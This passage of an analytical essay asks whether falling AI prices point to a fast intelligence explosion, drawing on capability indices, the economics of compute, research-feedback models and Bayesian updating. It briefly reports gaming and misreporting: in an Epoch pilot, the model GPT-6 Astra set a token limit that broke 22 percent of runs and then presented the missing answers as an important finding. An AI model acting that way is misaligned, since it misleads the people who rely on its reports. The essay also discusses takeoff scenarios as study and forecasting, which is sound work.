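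Some buyers already find frontier AI too expensive. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks aren't valuable enough to justify paying for Fable 5.2. But people with valuable work to do are spending more. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62 percent in a month, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI pays its own costs rather than list prices, so this measures how much its researchers use AI more than what they would pay for it.

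So far, the evidence favours Epoch and Redwood on whether people can afford new capabilities. But Ord's argument is still a good reason not to extend the price trend to abilities that no model has yet.

### How fast the frontier is moving

The broadest measure of the frontier is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks so that researchers can compare models even if they were tested on different ones. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale is linear, so a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but a score has no meaning on its own.

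Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026, five points above the previous record. The best score has risen 24 points in the fifteen months since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, or about 19 a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Bogaart and colleagues say that Fable 5.2 is above even this faster trend but caution that it is a single data point. Individual scores are also uncertain. The range for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, was 151.5 to 158.4, wider than Fable 5.2's lead over the previous record.

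METR's time horizon is easier to picture. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, a gain of 24 points in fifteen months would mean almost five doublings, or one about every three months. METR can't confirm this, because its tasks are now too easy for the best models. It said in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks.

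In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objects to this kind of extrapolation. He argues that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work, and that figures from inside OpenAI and Google point to far shorter horizons. OpenAI's report supports his claim about how long horizons currently are. In October 2026, its agents succeeded on 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours. A 50 percent horizon of 16 hours or more would imply much better results.

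The trend in the same report gives Naam less support. Success on the two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled from 23 percent in March, and success on the longer ones had risen from 13 percent. Naam says the horizon at 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. Both can be true, since a model can succeed much more often without becoming reliable.

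Progress looks more dramatic on paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects from the freelance platform Upwork that took people 29 hours on average. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The top score rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 15.8 percent in July 2026. By 10 November, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026).

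That is a doubling about every three months, though a score of 41 percent can double only once more. Some of the rise up to July came with better software around the models, so not all of it reflects better models. The second-best model scored only 21.3 percent, so in November half of this ability was available from only one developer. Nobody could have predicted the jump from a price series based on what competing models can already do.

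### How much of the progress comes from spending more

Developers have advanced the frontier partly by spending far more money. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of almost $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026.

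The price of an old capability falls when AI becomes more efficient. Progress at the frontier also comes from developers spending more, so it can slow down even if prices keep falling at the same rate.

For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose that each year a developer quadruples its training budget, hardware improves 1.43-fold, and training becomes six times more efficient, as Ho and colleagues estimated. The effective computation behind its best model then grows 4 × 1.43 × 6 = 34-fold a year. If the budget stops growing, annual growth drops to less than ninefold. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about two-fifths of the growth. The true share could be quite different, because the estimate of training efficiency is very uncertain and Anthropic spends much of its money on serving customers.

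The spending can't grow this fast indefinitely. Bogaart and colleagues report that the world's quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. A developer whose computing power grows faster than that has to take a larger share of the total each year. Investment in AI infrastructure is also approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* says that accelerating compute production further would require dramatic changes in the economy. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looked at Anthropic's plans and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

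Hardware is also improving faster for running models than for raw calculation. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running an agent depends heavily on memory and on how quickly chips communicate, and newer chips improve both. This lowers the price of using existing models more than it lowers the cost of training runs limited by raw calculation. Reinforcement learning benefits partly, since much of it consists of running the model.

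### What the best models can't yet do at any price

Epoch has also tested frontier models on its own office work. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

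The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. It also warns against reading the score as 65 percent of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier requirements first. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

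Epoch repeated the test in November with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capability index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that neither they nor the other four models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. The test had only eleven tasks, all from one research organisation, and models did much better on the freelance projects. But the result is a useful check on an index built from benchmarks, which mostly contain problems that are easy to grade.

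No model can yet do work like this at the required level, so that level of performance has no price. If Astra were ten times cheaper, the same money would buy ten times as many flawed experiments, and somebody would have to check them all. Price starts to matter once a model is good enough. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

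## Tracing how cheaper AI could speed up research and economic growth

The argument's fourth premise is that cheaper AI speeds up further progress, through research or through the wider economy. In research, an AI company could run more AI researchers on the chips it already has, and they could find ways to run still more. In the economy, cheaper AI could raise output, and the extra income could pay for more chips and more research. The research route could be much quicker because it doesn't depend on new factories, power stations or customers.

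### Which price falls add researchers

Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI research agents on 10,000 chips. If better software halves the computation each task needs, the same chips can do the work of 20,000 agents. The price of a task depends on markup, the price of computation, and the computation per task, but only a fall in computation per task lets a fixed stock of chips do more research. Cheaper chips increase the amount of research a company can do if it buys more of them.

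A cut in markup doesn't help a company's own research, because the company doesn't pay its own markup. When OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent, an outside researcher could buy five times as much of it with the same budget. But the savings OpenAI quantified came to about 30 percent, which would let its own chips do only about 1.4 times as much work.

The extra copies also have to be able to do the job. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that standard growth models treat quantity as a substitute for quality. They imply, implausibly, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A model with last year's abilities at a hundredth of the price is useful for little beyond the parts of research that last year's model could do.

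### The feedback loop in a simple model

Most of the quantitative debate uses a model that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 for the whole economy. Applied to AI, it looks like this:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, or how much work a fixed stock of chips can do, and R is research effort. The exponent λ is at most one and is lower if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and δ is a constant.

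While people do the research, R depends on the number of researchers. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

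Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, they finish it in a month and a half, and progress accelerates even though ideas are still getting harder to find.

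If λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Each doubling therefore takes about 11 percent less time than the previous one if r is 1.2, and about 35 percent more if r is 0.7. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Length of the fifth doubling | 98 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| Time to become 32 times as efficient | 296 days | 150 days | 121 days |
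| Time to become 1,000 times as efficient | 4.4 years | 300 days | 188 days |

At r = 1.2 the doublings get shorter so quickly that efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about nine months. That can't happen in reality, and Forethought expects r to fall towards zero as software approaches the physical limits of the hardware, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

Whether r is above or below 1 matters less in the short run than people tend to assume. At r = 0.7, software becomes 32 times as efficient in under ten months, which Forethought very roughly compares to today's yearly progress from software, hardware and spending combined. If superintelligence is a few doublings of efficiency beyond fully automated research, a takeoff in ability could be short even though each doubling takes longer than the last. If it is ten doublings away, reaching it would take four years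 at r = 0.7 but six months at r = 1.2.

The starting speed matters too. Forethought estimates that software efficiency currently doubles about every six months, and guesses that a huge number of automated researchers might shorten this to a month or two.

A lower λ makes the acceleration more gradual. With λ = 0.5 and r = 1.2, each doubling is only about 6 percent shorter than the last. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks even this overstates the acceleration. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles output, a second identical research team might repeat the first team's discovery. If research can usefully run in parallel only up to a limit, the speed of the loop also depends on how quickly better technology raises that limit.

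### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Most published estimates use the computation needed to train a model, or progress in older fields such as computer vision. The most relevant estimates come from Forethought and from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses computer vision. The ranges below have different confidence levels.

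| Source | Based on | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Forethought | Several areas of software | | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

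Almost every range includes 1, so these estimates don't show whether the loop would accelerate. The data behind them are also poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas from other fields that were used in language models. They think errors like this could make the estimates too high or too low.

Tadepalli's estimate matters most here because it uses price data. Its main source is the MIT study's finding that, for open models, the computation needed for a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 3.2-fold a year. Tadepalli combines this with three estimates of progress in training, which lowers the rate to about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two growth rates is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

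The same division shows how much can go wrong when someone puts a raw price trend into the model:

| What counts as the efficiency gain | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---:|---:|
| The whole fall in price, on Epoch AI's average | 13-fold | 3.0 |
| The MIT estimate for open models | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Tadepalli's combined estimate | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Only training improvements that help small models as much as large ones | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |

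Treating the whole 13-fold fall in prices as efficiency gains gives an r of 3, at which each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last. Removing the effects of markups and hardware brings r close to the threshold at which the loop can sustain itself. Tadepalli finds that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether it can, more than all the other inputs together. Price data would therefore be very valuable evidence about takeoff if corrected for markups and hardware, but is misleading without that correction.

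### Why efficiency isn't enough

In Tadepalli's model, a self-sustaining acceleration also requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough. Otherwise, the tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research. If AI did half of all research tasks in unlimited quantities, and people concentrated on the other half, research capacity would rise at most sixfold on Tadepalli's central assumptions. If AI did 90 percent of the tasks, it would rise at most about 370-fold.

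Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates AI's share from METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none longer, and that the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as the longer tasks in METR's set. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. Progress in capability therefore looks easily fast enough, with a central estimate of 3.45 against a threshold of 1. But METR's tasks are much tidier than most research, so the real figure could be much lower.

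Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, and only capability did in another 37 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent figure as the chance of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing what to research, which some forecasters expect to matter a lot.

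### Experiments need chips too

The most serious objection to the research loop is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and cheaper inference can only free up chips the company already has. Suppose a company uses 40 percent of its research chips to run AI researchers and 60 percent for experiments. If the same number of AI researchers can then run on a tenth as many chips, they need only 4 percent, and the company can run 1.6 times as many experiments. Any further savings could free up at most the remaining 4 percent.

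Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research effort comes from computation and one-third from researchers. On a common assumption about how the two combine, a thousand times as many researchers with the same chips would raise research effort only tenfold. This cuts every estimate of r to a third. Their own estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the others they consider also end up below 1.

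In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether researchers can make up for missing chips. They looked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, while computation was getting much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies respond to such a change by using far more computation per researcher, computation and researchers are probably good substitutes.

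The standard measure of how well researchers can substitute for chips is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If it is above 1, plentiful researchers can make up for scarce chips, but if it is below 1, the scarce input holds back progress. Whitfill and Wu estimated 2.58 with their basic model. When they assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models, the estimate was −0.10, effectively zero, which means that extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

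The result therefore depends on how large experiments have to be. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, more efficient algorithms don't reduce the required size, because they make experiments and frontier models more powerful by the same proportion. Whitfill and Wu can't tell from their data which of their two models is right, because they have only 27 observations and had to assume that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

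Forethought replies that AI researchers would find ways to use less computation. They could design experiments more carefully, stop them sooner, and work on things like prompting that don't require large training runs. They could also extrapolate from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Even so, Forethought lowers its estimate of r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 when the stock of chips is fixed.

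There is some evidence against relying on small experiments. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most computation to find and check. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would mostly find the less important improvements.

Software progress might still speed up a lot even if a limit on experiments prevented an explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a standard formula in which computation is a moderate bottleneck. With unlimited AI researchers and a fixed supply of chips, the pace of software progress in this formula levels off at about 30 times today's.

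### How many copies a company can run

Training a frontier model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train such a model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that this number would rise to millions within a few years. People therefore expect research to speed up sharply as soon as AI can do all of it.

Reasoning might require too much computation for that to happen. The first AI able to replace a human researcher might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. If it needed 3,000 seconds, ten million copies would do the work of only about 3,300 experts, which might make little difference to a large AI company.

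Falling costs would weaken this limit over time. If each task needed a tenth as much computation, the same chips would do the work of 33,000 experts. That tenfold reduction would take about two years at the MIT study's rate of efficiency progress, or eleven months if the whole 13-fold price fall came from efficiency. AIs doing research could presumably shorten this time by working to lower their own running costs.

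Expensive reasoning makes takeoff start earlier but last longer. A company willing to spend very large amounts on each answer can reach full automation sooner, but it can then run only a few copies of the AI until costs fall. If costs fall very quickly, the wait is short and this argument for a slow takeoff is much weaker.

So far, reasoning costs don't seem high enough to impose such a wait. Redwood Research found that using a model for tasks at the limit of its ability costs around 3 percent as much as using a person. That could change for harder research, where a model might need many long attempts.

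### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the loop's current strength. They found that making training ten times more efficient adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed an r of 1, which means the next tenfold improvement takes ten times as much research effort. For AI to supply that effort without more people or chips, each extra point has to make research about 15 percent more productive.

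To see whether it does, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was little clear evidence of a benefit, but in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, so the loop was a little over half as strong as it needed to be.

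That calculation could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold, or 2 to 4 percent per point. But Cunningham and colleagues also assumed that training efficiency improves threefold a year, and they cite another estimate of tenfold. Using the tenfold estimate in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough. They also believe the effect has been growing, which an average over 16 points would hide.

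Two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A loop too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster. In the same model, if people and chips keep increasing at their usual rates, a loop at 56 percent of the required strength makes software improve about 2.3 times as fast in the long run as it would with no loop. METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate is therefore compatible with a loop that could not sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips. To distinguish a self-sustaining loop from a weaker one, researchers would need to see whether progress keeps accelerating when the numbers of people and chips stay constant.

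The companies' own figures mostly show how much AI they use in research. Tadepalli says Anthropic divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated each. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of this work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, though people still supervised it and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Cunningham and colleagues summarise Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that engineers were merging about eight times as much code a day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and the quality of research decisions is a closer measure. When Anthropic compared decisions by people and by Claude, Mythos Preview's were better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the models of 2025.

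At OpenAI, the value of the AI that a typical researcher used in a day rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart that Willison describes. By October it was $2,400. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computation used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. These numbers show that researchers find AI worth using and that cheaper AI didn't lead OpenAI to spend less on it, but they don't measure how much faster the research went.

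METR has tried to measure AI's effect on research directly, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that each further 1 percent improvement took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at METR's assumed wage. METR then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, and they made only small contributions.

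Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that can pick only the low apples. A cheaper robot lowers the cost of picking those apples, but once they are gone, only a taller robot can pick more.

This may be a particular problem for savings on inference. It is easy to check whether a change to the serving software makes a model run faster, so AI is likely to be good at finding such changes early. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that some of these improvements are tightly limited. Software that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Sol's 20 percent saving at OpenAI could be the first of many or one of the last easy gains of its kind.

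### Nordhaus's test

The economist William Nordhaus proposed assessing the economic route by tracking how spending on a good, as a share of the economy, changes as the good gets cheaper. If the share rises, rapid progress in producing the good accounts for more and more of total growth. If the share falls, the good becomes abundant but economically unimportant, and growth depends on whatever is still expensive.

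The elasticity of substitution determines which of these happens. When the price of AI falls 13-fold relative to everything else, spending on AI relative to everything else changes by a factor of 13^(σ − 1), where σ is the elasticity. At σ = 0.5, people use 3.6 times as much AI but relative spending on it falls to about 28 percent of its old level. At σ = 1.5, they use 47 times as much and relative spending rises about 3.6-fold. Here is what that does to an AI sector that starts at 1 percent of the economy, if prices keep falling 13-fold a year:

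| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start | 1% | 1% |
| After one year | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| After two years | 0.08% | 12% |
| After three years | 0.02% | 32% |

The same price trend leads to an economic takeoff in one column and to almost nothing in the other.

Jones, whose 1995 model underlies the estimates of r, thinks the low-elasticity case is more realistic for the economy as a whole. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), he and Christopher Tonetti call the expensive remaining tasks "weak links". These tasks limit output however cheap the others become. For example, a company with unlimited free software still needs buildings, permits and people who can agree on what to build.

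Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI can do unlimited amounts of work that used to account for 2 percent of spending. Output rises by about 2 percent. If the work used to account for half of spending, output doubles, or quadruples if all the displaced workers move to the other half. Making that work even cheaper then adds nothing. But if AI takes over another tenth of all tasks, so that it does 60 percent, and the displaced workers again move to the remaining tasks, output rises to 6.25 times its original level. When weak links limit output, growth depends mainly on AI becoming able to do new tasks, so the economic route needs the third premise more than it first appeared to.

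Research outside AI has a similar problem, since developing drugs and materials takes laboratories as well as ideas. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that cognitive work has an exponent of about 0.7 in research, with physical work and equipment making up the rest. A thousand times as much thinking with the same laboratories would then raise research effort about 126-fold. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between cognitive and physical inputs. If the elasticity is lower, the fixed supply of laboratories limits how far additional thinking can raise research effort.

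### What has happened to AI spending

Spending on AI has so far risen quickly as prices have fallen. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue is roughly tripling each year, and Anthropic's has grown much faster. If a 13-fold fall in prices were the only cause of a tripling in revenue, the elasticity would be about 1.4, which is on the explosive side of Nordhaus's test.

But the models also got much better, and many companies were using them for the first time. The elasticity is 1 if those changes alone would have tripled spending at constant prices, but only about 0.5 if they would have raised it tenfold, in which case falling prices held spending down. Anthropic's accounts suggest that these other causes were large, because its revenue rose sharply while its average markup was rising. The estimate depends just as much on the choice of price series. If falling prices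 caused the whole threefold rise in spending, using Zhu's 1.7-fold average fall instead of Epoch's 13-fold one would imply an elasticity of about 3.

Spending on AI is still low. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $68 billion a year, less than a tenth of a percent of world output. Investment in AI infrastructure is far larger, but it reflects what investors expect customers to buy later. Revenue also understates what users gain, since many people would pay far more for a chatbot than they do.

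There is little sign of faster growth in the wider economy yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. They may be underestimating its effect, but 0.8 percent is far below the doubling in four years that Christiano's definition uses.

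Falling prices could affect AI development through revenue well before their effects appear in national statistics. After the Luna price cut, OpenAI needs customers to buy five times as much to bring in the same revenue, and even more to make the same profit, because the extra usage takes more computation. The price cut could help pay for the next model if customers buy ten times as much, but it leaves OpenAI with less money for research if they buy only three times as much.

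## Deciding how much a price fall should change a forecast

The argument's last step is to raise the estimated chance of a fast takeoff because prices have fallen. The size of that increase depends on how likely the same fall would have been without a fast takeoff. If prices would have fallen just as steeply either way, the fall is no evidence about takeoff, however large it is.

Suppose a fast takeoff means that AI goes from fully automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a year, and a forecaster gives this a 30 percent chance before looking at any prices. She thinks a tenfold yearly fall in the price of a given performance level is 90 percent likely if a fast takeoff is coming and 60 percent likely if it isn't. All three numbers are illustrative. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false, which here is 90/60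 = 1.5. Bayes' rule then gives the new forecast:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 30 percent chance is odds of 30 to 70. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 gives 45 to 70, which is a 39 percent chance, or 45/(45 + 70).

A starting point of 30 percent is close to some forecasters' estimates from a few years ago, though they used Christiano's economic definition. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a debate from around the end of 2021, reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, even though he was the best-known defender of the gradual view. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 69 percent chance that world output would double in four years before it doubled in one.

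### What each ratio commits a forecaster to

| Chance of the fall if a fast takeoff is coming | Chance of the fall if not | Likelihood ratio | Forecast after the fall | Forecast if prices had fallen less |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 82% | 1.1 | 32% | 19% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% | 10% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 56% | 6% |

A forecaster who uses a likelihood ratio of 1.1 must believe that ordinary engineering, distillation and competition had more than an 80% chance of producing the price fall even if no fast takeoff were coming. Using a ratio of 3 means believing that prices would probably have fallen much more slowly without a fast takeoff on the way.

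The last column helps check the choice of ratio. Someone who raises their forecast of a fast takeoff to 39 percent because prices fell tenfold has to accept that a smaller fall would have lowered it to 10 percent. If a threefold fall wouldn't have lowered their forecast that much, their actual ratio is closer to 1.1.

Price falls in different years, or on different tests, share most of their causes, so they shouldn't be counted as independent evidence. Counting them that way, with a ratio of 1.5 for each, would raise a 30 percent forecast to 59 percent after three years of tenfold falls, or to 76 percent after five tests that all show the same fall. After one year of steep falls, both hypotheses predict another, so the second year should change the forecast much less than the first. Someone who settled on 30 percent in 2026 had probably already heard about falling prices, and shouldn't adjust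 for them again.

A ratio of 1.5 might also have nothing to do with the *speed* of takeoff. "No fast takeoff" covers two very different futures, one in which takeoff is gradual and one in which AI progress stalls and there is no takeoff at all. Here are the same forecaster's beliefs with the two separated:

| | Before | Chance of a tenfold yearly fall | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast takeoff | 30% | 90% | 39% |
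| Gradual takeoff | 40% | 90% | 52% |
| No takeoff | 30% | 20% | 9% |

The bottom two rows give the price fall an average chance of 60 percent, weighted by how likely she thought each row was, so this is the original calculation in more detail. Her forecast of a fast takeoff rises to 39 percent only because a stall has become less likely, and her forecast of a gradual takeoff rises in the same proportion.

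Continued price falls are evidence against a stall. In the discussion that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, the writer Gwern argues that a long trend consists of many separate techniques, each of which helps for a while and then levels off, so the trend ends if nobody finds the next one. But the trend is weak evidence about takeoff speed. Christiano expects steady growth, while Yudkowsky expects steady growth followed by sudden catastrophe, and Astral Codex Ten points out that the two forecasts look the same until the catastrophe happens.

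### Prices that fell without a takeoff

Other technologies offer some help in judging how often prices fall steeply without a takeoff. Epoch AI's report compares AI with four of them, over periods that Pplware lists:

| | Period | Fall per year | Natural logarithm of the fall | AI's fall as a multiple, in logarithms |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Household electricity, US | 1892–1973 | 1.05-fold | 0.05 | 54 |
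| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16-fold | 0.15 | 18 |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51-fold | 0.41 | 6 |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84-fold | 0.61 | 4 |
| AI at a given test score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold | 2.56 | |

Roodman and Bye say that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing did. They are comparing how fast the logarithms of the prices fell, which means that the price of sequencing took a little over four years to fall as far as the price of AI falls in one. In dollars, the gap is larger. After one year at these rates, sequencing that cost $1,000 would cost $543 and AI that cost $1,000 would cost $77, a sevenfold difference. After two years, the difference would be 50-fold. Logarithms are the fairer measure because they give the same ratio over any number of years.

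The harder problem is that AI's price is measured for a given test score, which isn't what people buy. Two models with the same score on a science test can differ greatly in how useful they are, whereas people bought electricity by the kilowatt-hour, and a kilowatt-hour was the same in 1973 as in 1892. According to Pplware, Epoch AI acknowledges that its AI figure combines varied and changing services, while the other series follow market prices for goods that are probably more uniform.

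The choice of unit can greatly change how fast a price falls. For example, the price of the cheapest computer that could beat a strong chess player would have fallen faster than the price of a calculation, because both better chips and better chess programs would have lowered it. Epoch AI's measure of AI prices includes software gains of this kind, but the price of computing does not.

The contrast nearly disappears with a different measure of AI prices. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) collects cost histories for 66 technologies. In natural logarithms, the cost of a transistor fell by 0.50 a year and that of DNA sequencing by 0.84, over an earlier and shorter period than Epoch AI's. Zhu's index of quality-adjusted AI prices falls by 0.51 a year, about as fast as the cost of transistors and more slowly than that of DNA sequencing.

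Of the 66 technologies, 53 had a statistically clear fall in cost, while nuclear electricity became more expensive. Only five had costs that fell more than about 1.13-fold a year: DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, computer memory and laser diodes. A 13-fold yearly fall would be far faster than any in this collection.

The total fall in AI prices is less unusual than its speed. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013, after inflation. At 13-fold a year, AI prices fall nearly that far in three years. Transistor prices fell roughly a hundred-million-fold over the 38 years in Farmer and Lafond's data, and AI prices would take about seven years to match that at their current rate. World output never came close to doubling within four years during those 38 years. Cheap transistors did make modern AI possible, so they may yet cause a takeoff, but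 with a delay of decades.

None of this supplies the forecaster's 60 percent. No technology in the collection fell in price tenfold a year, and none led to a takeoff, so we can't calculate from it how often such a fall happens without a takeoff. An unusually steep fall does suggest that AI is different in some way, perhaps because AI research feeds back into itself, or simply because AI is software. A better model can replace an old one everywhere in a day, without the new production line that a better battery needs, and distillation lets a developer copy much of what a rival achieved.

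### How much a price trend normally varies

Farmer and Lafond also tested how well cost trends predict later costs. They made forecasts using only the data available at past dates, then compared them with what happened. Long-term trends mostly persisted, so a steady rate of decline is normal for an improving technology, and another year of it shouldn't be surprising.

Their model treats the logarithm of the price as a random walk with a trend:

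log price this year = log price last year + average yearly change + random shock

A shock is permanent, so forecasts become less certain the further ahead they go. If the shocks typically have size K, and a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes, the standard error of a forecast τ years ahead is:

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

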